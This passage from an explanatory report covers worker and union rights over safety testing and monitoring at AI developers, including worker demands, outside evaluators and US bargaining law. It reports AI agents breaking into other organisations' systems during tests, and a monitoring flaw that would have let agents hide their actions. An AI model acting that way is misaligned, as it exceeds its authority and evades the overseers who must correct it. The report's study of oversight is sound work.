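# Employee and union rights to safety testing and monitoring at AI developers

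## What rights are at issue, and who would hold them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, their staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. After release, other staff monitor the model in use and investigate incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts beyond its authority. Management normally decides what to test, who sees the results and whether to proceed. Labour rights to safety testing and monitoring would shift some of this decision-making to workers, or to a union or elected body that represents them.

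Workers in mining, aviation and some other industries already take part in safety checks of their workplaces. The idea is new at frontier AI developers, and as of early December 2026 no known collective agreement gave their research staff a say in testing or monitoring. The subject therefore consists mostly of demands, proposals and general labour law written with other workplaces in mind.

The question of employee rights became urgent in the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents at the end of that month and discussed them again in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta made a similar admission,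 according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI's investigators found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. In an article The Irish Times carried in September, nine people said that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do. Some AI researchers formed groups to press for lasting safeguards. One, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

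### Testing, monitoring and information

A testing right is a right of workers or their representatives to examine a system or workplace for hazards themselves, or to choose who does. At an AI developer, the simplest use would be an evaluation before release. A committee elected by staff would choose a test that the company had not run, get access to the unreleased model and the necessary computing time, and report its findings. The choice of tester matters because few people outside the specialist teams could run such a test well. After the July breach, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). The company's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the wider review. This was real outside scrutiny, but the company chose the examiners,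 whereas with a testing right staff could have chosen some of them.

A monitoring right is a right to see, on a continuing basis, how a system behaves in use, including its logs and alerts. If an agent working for a customer tried to open a system it had no permission to enter and set off an alarm, a staff representative with this right would see the alert when the security team did, without having to ask. The exact wording of the right would matter a lot. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that by the company's own account the earliest of its incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On that account, a right to see only alerts would probably have given staff nothing to examine between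 April and July, but a right to read the transcripts might have given them something.

"Monitoring" can also mean an employer's surveillance of its workers, which is easy to confuse with the monitoring of AI systems. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta runs a programme that collects employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models, and that more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against it. The two kinds of monitoring will sometimes overlap in practice. A coding agent's log is also partly a record of the engineer who gave it the task, so a representative who reads the log to check on the agent also reads about a colleague.

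An information right is a right to obtain safety records that the employer holds, such as test results and the full internal report on an incident. In August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026) covered them for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the headline also mentioned what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Staff with an information right could ask for what the company chose not to release, perhaps under a promise of confidentiality. A separate testing right is worth having because staff could not use an information right to get results from a test that nobody had run.

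### From being told to stopping the work

Each of these rights can be weak or strong. The differences are easiest to see in a single case, say the planned release of a new agent:

1. Being told. The company sends the evaluation results to staff representatives. They can read them and complain, and the company owes them no reply.
2. Being consulted. The company has to present the results and its plan while the decision is still open, and hear what the representatives think before it decides. It may then release the agent anyway.
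3. Having to agree. The release waits until the representatives consent, or until an outside body settles the disagreement.
4. Being able to stop the work. A representative, or any worker, who believes that the release or the test is dangerous can halt it, and it stays halted until someone has reviewed it. This is a stop-work right.

A union's ordinary right to bargain is stronger than a right to be consulted but weaker than a right to veto. An employer with a duty to bargain must negotiate in good faith but does not have to make concessions. Whether the union wins any depends on its leverage, and ultimately on whether its members would strike.

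These rights also don't follow a strict order of strength. A worker who can pause a test for an hour, after which a manager restarts it, may have less power than a committee whose consent the company needs before the test begins. Consent rights suit decisions that a company plans weeks ahead, while a right to stop work suits cases where someone has to decide at once, such as when a night-shift worker notices a problem on a screen.

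On 27 June, before the breach, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios's account of the company's own technical report. A different internal team had noticed warning signs a month earlier. The people on call apparently had the authority to act on these signals. A labour right would have also given a say to people who answer to their colleagues instead of to a manager, and protected anyone who called a halt and turned out to be wrong. It is unclear whether those people would have read the alert differently.

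### What makes a right binding

A right binds a company when someone outside it can make management comply. One way to create such a right is a statute that puts a duty on employers and allows a worker, a union or an inspector to go to a court or a public agency when an employer ignores it.

The other route is a collective agreement, a written settlement between an employer and a union on the terms of work. In the usual American arrangement, a union that thinks the employer has broken a clause files a grievance. If the two sides cannot resolve it, they take it to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both accept, and a court can enforce the ruling. Countries differ in how far their courts will enforce the agreement itself, but the wording matters everywhere. An arbitrator can apply a clause that gives representatives the evaluation results ten days before release, but can do almost nothing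 with a company's promise to take safety seriously.

A company policy is weaker than a contract or a law, because the management that wrote it can rewrite it. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, Google published a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The commitment disappeared from its public website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. In response to recent cyber incidents, Anthropic planned changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. These may well be good measures, but Anthropic can also amend them when it likes unless a contract or a law requires them.

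Writing these rights into a statute would not guarantee them either. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main American law on private-sector unions. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the Columbia law professor Kate Andrias writes that employers who illegally fire organisers or fail to bargain in good faith face penalties "so weak that they are nearly nonexistent". Andrias is advocating more organising, so she is not a neutral source, but her point applies to any testing right that relies on the same enforcement.

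### Recognition and the bargaining unit

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that acts for a group of workers. Before it can start, the employer has to accept the union as a bargaining partner, which is called recognition. Employers sometimes grant recognition voluntarily, but in other cases they do so only because the law compels them. In Great Britain, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides disputed claims. Two unions applied to it in November 2026 on behalf of Google DeepMind staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED.

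Union recognition does not itself give workers a right to safety testing. It opens negotiation over a range of subjects that may be narrow. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions at DeepMind asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. In American law, an employer must bargain over a "mandatory subject" if the union asks, but can refuse to discuss other matters. Whether a union can require an employer to bargain over the testing of an AI model therefore depends largely on whether that testing counts as part of anyone's working conditions.

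The bargaining unit is the group of workers that a recognised union represents. Its boundary determines who benefits from an agreement and, at an AI developer, what information its members can see. A unit made up of the people who run evaluations would know which tests to ask for. If the unit covered one office and the evaluation team worked in another country, the representatives would depend on what management chose to share.

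Several related arrangements fall short of union recognition or do not require it. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that the British union Prospect has an agreement with Google that lets it speak to the company's UK staff. This gives Prospect access to staff so it can recruit, but Google does not have to negotiate with it. A safety representative is a worker elected by colleagues or appointed by a union to inspect the workplace, investigate hazards and raise them on behalf of all workers. A works council is an elected body of employees with statutory rights to information, consultation or consent within a company.

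In the United States, the law also protects concerted activity, which means employees acting together, or for one another, over their working conditions, with or without a union. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that two employees and a sign are enough to qualify. That is a blogger's interpretation, and the action must still concern working conditions. The law protects employees who make a demand, but it does not require their employer to agree.

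### One person's protection and a group's right

Whistleblower law protects individuals from dismissal or other punishment for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. It mainly helps people who have already discovered a problem, and it does not entitle anyone to look for one. Under a collective right, representatives would receive the test results whether or not anyone suspected a problem, and a successor would replace any representative who left the company.

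The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI, shows the limits of acting alone. According to The Irish Times, colleagues wrote to one another that he had only said publicly what they had all been saying. He got worldwide attention, but by quitting he gave up his place inside the company and could no longer see what it tested.

Contracts can also stop people from speaking out. Sofia Liguori, a former Google DeepMind researcher, published the terms of her employment, which barred her from sharing negative opinions of the company for life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses. A clause like that could also undermine a collective right, because a representative who could read every incident report but never criticise the company would be of little use to colleagues.

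Individual and collective rights overlap. DeepMind staff want the right to refuse work on projects they find morally objectionable. Each person would exercise this right alone, but Steinhorn reports that organisers want it written into a collective agreement. It is a smaller power than a stop-work right, because the project continues with someone else when an engineer refuses.

### Who does the work

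AI is the product of "chains of engineers, contractors, cloud workers, data annotators, content moderators and vendors", as Andrias writes, but American employers have to bargain only with their own employees. Any right to test or monitor would therefore have to start with one part of the workforce, and the parts differ greatly in what they can see.

Research and engineering staff see the most of a developer's safety testing and monitoring because they train the models, design and run the evaluations, and respond to alarms. They are also expensive to hire and hard to replace, which gives them leverage that few other workers have. Most discussion of testing rights is about this group.

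Product staff turn models into services that customers use, so they are well placed to see how a system behaves after release. Management can move them into safety work at short notice, so a bargaining unit defined by job title could be out of date within a week. Anthropic, for example, seconded 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security after its incidents, ITPro reported.

Another group is the contracted raters and testers who label data, score a model's answers or probe it for faults, often as employees of another firm. They may be the first to see a model misbehave, but they may wait longer than anyone else to learn what came of it. This group also overlaps with developers' own staff, since Meta employees drafted into an AI team told Bansal that their new work involved labelling data. Outside testing firms pose a harder problem. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July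 happened in a third party's evaluation environment, and an agreement between Anthropic and its own staff would not by itself have given anyone access to that firm's logs.

Building staff, such as security guards, do not see the models in their work, but they have the most visible union of the four groups. SEIU-United Service Workers West represents about 14,000 security officers in California. The sites they guard include the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). In late August Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after a contractor warned of a strike, though the union said it had neither authorised nor threatened one. Thousands of guards walked out over pay and benefits on 18 September, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding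 Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026). Their union negotiates with 15 security contractors and employers, including Allied Universal and Securitas, but a contract with Allied Universal cannot oblige Anthropic to show anyone an evaluation.

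## What have workers at AI companies asked for, and what have they won?

Most demands from inside AI companies have come from research, engineering and product staff, usually in open letters and without a union. The best-known early case is the 2018 protest over Project Maven. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Lovely recounts that employees asked Google to get out of its Pentagon contract and that the company let it lapse in 2019. Lovely calls the opposition widespread but gives no number. Google also published a commitment on weapons, which it dropped in 2025. The protest changed what Google did, but the project continued under Palantir, which took over the contract, and Maven later became the Pentagon's route to using Anthropic's models in classified work.

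In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, list the four commitments they wanted from companies:

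- no agreements that bar people from criticising risks
- an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns
- support for open criticism
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information after other channels have failed

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company agreed debate was crucial, which committed it to very little. OpenAI did drop contract clauses that required employees to keep silent and let the company revoke their stock options. But The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dated that change to May 2024, so the June letter can't have caused it.

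Amazon employees asked for a standing role in the company's decisions about AI. Their open letter, published by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, is undated but mentions the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It has 1,235 employee signatories, from principal engineers to warehouse pickers, and 4,034 supporters outside Amazon. The employees want working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" of decisions about whether and how their parts of the company use AI, how AI-related layoffs happen, and how to limit side effects such as environmental damage. This is more power than the other letters sought for workers, but the groups would deal with AI in Amazon's own workplaces, and the signatories did not ask to test the models Amazon builds. When the press reported the letter in November 2025, Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser responded by defending the company's climate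 commitments, including its goal of net-zero carbon by 2040.

Workers objected to military use again in 2026. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Over 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of all classified work. Google later granted the Pentagon classified access for "any lawful use", and OpenAI and several other companies made similar deals. Anthropic had refused such a deal without guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Lovely does not attribute the refusal to a staff letter. Signing also carried some risk at Google, which had fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. After the letters failed,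 Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise, and their demands mostly concerned harmful uses and ethical oversight.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. More than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen firms asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. Anthropic publicly endorsed the petition. The petition asked nothing of employers directly, and Amodei's signature suggests it put little pressure on them.

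In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, some employees asked their own executives to pause development until safeguards caught up, The Irish Times reported. Two days after the resignation, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition has no known public membership figure, and reports of its launch describe its general aim but don't list specific demands. It has since begun helping employees who want to organise, according to Astral Codex Ten.

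### Few have asked for tests, logs or records

Sorted by the three rights, the demands look like this:

| What staff sought | Who sought it | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Testing right | None of these groups | |
| Monitoring right | None of these groups | |
| Information right | "Right to Warn" (13 signatories), in part | Would protect people who disclose what they already know, but give them no new records |
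| Limits on how AI is used | Project Maven protesters; Google and OpenAI staff jointly (about 1,100); Google staff on classified work (over 600); Amazon staff (1,235) | Amazon staff also wanted a say over workplace AI and layoffs |
| Control over the pace of AI | "Pacing the Frontier" (over 1,100) | Addressed to the US government |
| Enforcement of existing promises | Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | Could come to include any of the three rights |

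Five of these seven efforts are about what AI is used for or how fast it advances. Nobody asked for a staff committee with the power to run its own evaluations, or for elected representatives who could read the logs. The blog Astral Codex Ten has suggested that employees demand figures on how companies divide their computing power, which would be an information right, but no staff group is known to have adopted the proposal.

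One likely reason is that the research staff behind many of these letters already run evaluations and read logs as part of their jobs, but lack a say in what the company does with the results. That explanation works less well for product staff and contractors, who see less of the evaluations and logs. It may also be easier to gather signatures against a contract than for a committee with a computing budget.

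### The September pledges

The concession closest to a testing right came from executives. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Anthropic committed to stronger assessment by outsiders. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Such embedded evaluators come from outside organisations and work inside the company for a time, with access to its models, records and some of its staff.

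It's hard to say how much of this the staff won. They had been pressing executives all that week, and Altman had told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But METR had published its alarming report on the Hugging Face breach only two weeks earlier, and members of Congress were calling for investigations. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its programme in November.

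### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The date comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals in a statement on 9 October, but the reason for them is disputed.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and wanted to see their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the company suspected of passing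 on the information. Some of the chats had disappearing messages switched on. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI gave the three researchers different reasons for firing them. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email, but an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

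In a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not accuse them of a leak in that statement. "Fired over a leak" therefore describes the company's reported suspicion, and no published evidence settles whether that suspicion was correct. In the opinion of Astral Codex Ten's blogger, the accusations now look false.

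On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. No other staff demand of the period came as close to asking directly for testing and monitoring. But the access would have gone to outside organisations, and the people asking for it had already lost their jobs. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, a programme that depends on staff talking to outsiders would suffer.

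### How far the companies have kept their word

Anthropic has moved further than OpenAI. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the internal design of a model) stay off limits. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

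Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. METR published reviews of two other sections of that report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year by then, so these reviews alone don't show what the new access has added.

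OpenAI had tried a form of embedded evaluation before it made any pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They worked on site with an escort, using devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not checked the fixes. The pilot supports the case for outside testing, since the researchers found flaws that the company had missed.

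In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope.
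- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

These projects are useful, but they fall well short of employee-like access. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A larger gap, according to thezvi, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants someone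 to do this.

### Who chooses the evaluators and sees the findings

NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which has led experts to question the evaluators' independence. Some employees will have helped choose them as part of their jobs, but on management's behalf. No known account of either programme mentions a staff vote, an elected representative or even a formal consultation.

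Employees do serve as sources for assessors, but Anthropic and OpenAI handle this differently. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except for a few categories such as model architecture. OpenAI's management approves in advance a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

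Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Without logs that show the gap, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

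Most employees will apparently see only the findings that the public sees. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Goodfire's work is a partial exception because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use it to make models safer. However, their access depends on their jobs, and management can change who holds those jobs. Neither company is known to have promised its employees the unredacted results.

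## Can a US union make an AI company bargain over safety testing?

An American AI company would have to negotiate with a recognised union over pay, hours and its own employees' safety. It could probably refuse to discuss most clauses about how it tests a model or when it releases one. The main exceptions are clauses that tie testing to employees' working conditions.

The NLRA requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". These are mandatory subjects. Most other lawful topics are permissive subjects, which either side may raise and the other may decline to discuss. The Supreme Court recognised this distinction in *Borg-Warner* (1958), according to Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*.

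### A duty to talk but not to agree

Suppose a union of research engineers wants a limit on overnight on-call shifts. This is a mandatory subject of bargaining because it concerns hours. The company must meet with the union, give it relevant information and consider its proposals, and it generally can't change the shifts on its own during negotiations. But the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* explains that if honest negotiation ends in deadlock, known as impasse, the company may put its last offer into effect. The union can strike for a better offer.

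A union might also want a vote on when the company releases new models. If that is a permissive subject, the union can keep asking for it, and if the company agrees, the clause is as enforceable as one on pay. But the guidance for unions in the NLRB's *Collective bargaining* forbids them to insist on a permissive subject to impasse, or to make further bargaining depend on it. The NLRB also lists strikes over issues unrelated to employment terms as unlawful union conduct. Good faith is no defence, so if the release vote is a permissive subject, a union would break the law by insisting on it to impasse even if it sincerely believed the vote would prevent a disaster.

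### Fibreboard and the core of entrepreneurial control

A union represented the maintenance workers at Fibreboard's factory in Emeryville, California. In July 1959, four days before their contract expired, the company told the union that it had decided to give their work to a contractor and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. It expected to save about $225,000 a year. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first, and upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

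The Court reasoned that the contractor's employees did the same work in the same plant, and that the company made no new capital investment. The savings came from cutting staff, fringe benefits and overtime, which unions and employers were used to negotiating. The Court also noted that nearly a quarter of 1,687 union contracts in a government study already limited subcontracting in some way.

An AI developer would come close to these facts if it dismissed its evaluation team and hired an outside firm to run the same tests under the same managers. The outside assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic brought in this autumn differ because they supplement the work of existing staff and aren't known to have replaced anyone.

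Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but worried that employers would have to bargain over nearly everything. In a separate opinion joined by two other justices, he wrote that employers have no duty to bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery or going out of business. He also thought it "hardly conceivable" that an employer would have to negotiate over product design, advertising or financing. But he included working hours, rest periods, the amount of work expected and "what safety practices are observed" among the subjects that do require bargaining.

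Stewart's opinion has been influential, though it was not the Court's holding, and it works against a union that wants a say over AI models. Choosing what to build and when to sell it looks a lot like product design, but the number of evaluations each employee must finish in a week looks more like a condition of employment.

### First National Maintenance and the balancing test

The U.S. Supreme Court drew on Stewart's reasoning in the second leading case, *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). First National had about 35 workers cleaning and maintaining a nursing home in Brooklyn. The company was losing money and wanted its weekly fee raised from $250 to $500. When the nursing home didn't agree, First National ended the contract, dismissed the workers on three days' notice, and refused their newly elected union's request to bargain. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that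 First National did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract.

The majority sorted management decisions by how they relate to employment:

- Choices about advertising, financing and "product type and design" affect employment only indirectly. Employers can make them alone.
- Production quotas, work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about the relationship between employer and employee. Employers must bargain over them.
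- Some decisions cost people their jobs but turn on something else, such as whether a customer is profitable. For these, the Court weighed the benefit of bargaining against the burden on the business.

In First National's case, the Court found that the burden bargaining would place on the business outweighed its benefits. It thought a union would mostly try to delay a closure, while management might need "speed, flexibility, and secrecy". It also noted that few union contracts gave workers a say in such decisions.

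A court would probably treat a decision to release a model as a product choice and not apply the balancing test, because a release doesn't usually eliminate jobs at the company. If a court did apply the test, the company could argue that a union vote would expose its plans and let competitors launch first.

The Court's balancing test also leaves out benefits to the public. The Court weighed the benefit "for labor-management relations and the collective-bargaining process", so evidence that a union vote would prevent accidents outside the company might not count for much. This seems to be the biggest legal obstacle to a union role in AI testing, since preventing such accidents is the main reason to want that role.

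### Bargaining over the effects

An employer that can make a decision alone must still bargain over the decision's effects on employees, which is called effects bargaining. The U.S. Supreme Court required this bargaining to happen "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". First National, the employer in that case, eventually agreed on severance pay with the union. Effects bargaining can also cover transfers to other jobs or notice of layoffs.

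The distinction between bargaining over a decision and bargaining over its effects matters even when the same people lose their jobs either way. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette cut two days of its print edition as it moved to all-digital publishing, and laid off two employees. The NLRB (2022) recounted that its general counsel had not claimed the paper had to bargain over going digital. The administrative law judge, who hears such cases before the board does, still found that the paper had a duty to bargain over the layoffs as an effect of that decision.

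Suppose an AI developer plans to release an agent that will need overnight monitoring. The company could probably approve the release without the union, but it would have to bargain over who works nights, how much rest they get and what they are paid. Those talks might reveal problems before launch, for example if the union showed that three people could not watch all the alerts. The company would have to discuss their workload, but it could still release the agent. The NLRB acknowledges in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that telling a change that is subject to bargaining from one in the basic direction of a business "may present a difficult legal question".

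### Whose safety counts?

Open Casebook's *Right to Know and the NLRA* says employees' own health and safety is "indisputably" a mandatory subject of bargaining, citing a 1983 appeals court ruling in a case brought by the oil and chemical workers' union. At an AI developer, prompting a model to produce violent material every shift may harm the employees who do it, and a union could demand shorter shifts or counselling for them. It could also bargain over the safety of staff who handle hazardous substances to check a model's laboratory advice.

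Harm to the public from a company's product usually falls outside the duty to bargain, because the Supreme Court has limited mandatory bargaining to issues that settle "an aspect of the relationship between the employer and the employees". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the direct victim was another company. A union could bargain over any late hours OpenAI's staff worked to deal with the breach, but it would have a much harder time arguing that the evaluation that led to the breach was a condition of their employment.

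One reply is that AI employees are also members of the public, so a catastrophe would ruin their working conditions along with everything else. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this argument would work, because the harm would have to fall on working conditions more than on the rest of life. The blog cites no case for that rule, but its doubt seems right, because otherwise a union could make almost any employer bargain over nuclear weapons or climate policy.

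The subjects that employers must bargain over could still change. In 1947 Congress considered a fixed list that would have covered safety only "at the place of employment". It chose the broader phrase "terms and conditions of employment", partly so that the NLRB could adapt it to different industries. Employers have since had to bargain over subjects as varied as profit-sharing and contract clauses on race discrimination. A future board could decide that model testing is so central to an evaluation team's work that employers must bargain over it, although the courts would have to accept this.

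### Nurses, pharmacists and patient safety

Nurses can more easily connect their own conditions to other people's safety. If a hospital gives a nurse eight patients instead of five, the nurse has more work and each patient gets less attention. A union can argue for a limit on patients per nurse purely as a limit on workload, and patients benefit even if no one mentions them in the legal argument.

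In *Virginia Mason Hospital* (2011), the NLRB rejected an argument employers sometimes make, that management should decide how to protect patients because protecting them is a hospital's purpose. In January 2006, the Seattle hospital began requiring nurses who hadn't had a flu vaccine to wear a mask or take antiviral medication. Their union, which represented about 600 nurses, complained that the hospital hadn't bargained. An administrative law judge sided with the hospital, but the board reversed that finding by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the mask rule "plainly affected" the nurses' working conditions and that hospitals have the same duty to bargain as other employers.

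The majority relied partly on a 2003 decision about King Soopers, a grocery chain that made its pharmacists use scanners to check prescriptions. The scanners were meant to protect customers, but the company still had to bargain because it had changed how the pharmacists worked. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have to bargain before ordering its evaluators to use an automated grader instead of reading transcripts themselves.

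The board later ruled against the nurses' union, however. Littler's *NLRB Finds Union Waiver in Two Recent Decisions* reports that the union had waived its right to bargain, in the board's view, by signing a contract that let the hospital "implement improved operational methods and procedures". The law firm called the board's reliance on such general language surprising. An AI company would probably ask for a similar clause, and a union that accepted it could lose its right to bargain over new testing procedures.

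### Newsroom ethics codes

Newspapers have argued that their credibility depends on controlling some of what their journalists do. In the 1970s the Pottstown Mercury in Pennsylvania imposed a code of ethics on its staff without bargaining, and sent two employees warning letters. The NLRB first decided that the paper had to bargain over the penalties, because the threat of discipline affected employees' job security, but not over the code itself. The D.C. Circuit (1980) did not think the board could separate a rule from its penalty in this way, and sent the case back.

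In *Peerless Publications, Inc.* (1987), named after the Mercury's owner, the NLRB set a new test. To impose such a rule without bargaining, an employer must show that the rule protects the "core purposes of the enterprise". The rule must also be narrowly drawn and apply only to the employees it needs to cover. The Mercury's code failed because it was vague, applied to maintenance workers as well as reporters, and restricted people's private lives and political activity. The board ordered the paper to withdraw the entire code.

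An AI developer might use the same defence for a rule that stops researchers from discussing unreleased models with outside safety organisations, but it would struggle to succeed. By the time of the Virginia Mason case, the NLRB had largely confined the *Peerless* test to newspapers, whose editorial independence has constitutional protection. Brian Hayes, the dissenting member, thought the test applied to other industries too, and a future board could agree with him. Even then, the company's rule would have to be narrow.

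Both comparisons help a union much more when management imposes a rule on staff than when the union wants to impose one on management. The Mercury's union could challenge the ethics code, but the decision did not give it a vote on what the paper printed.

### Six clauses put to the test

A union at an AI developer might propose the six clauses below. The ratings come from applying this kind of legal analysis to new facts, not from rulings on these clauses. Small changes in wording could change several of the ratings.

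| Proposed clause | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for staff who report bad results | Likely mandatory | Concerns discipline and dismissal |
| Notice before the company automates research jobs | Likely mandatory | Makes effects bargaining possible |
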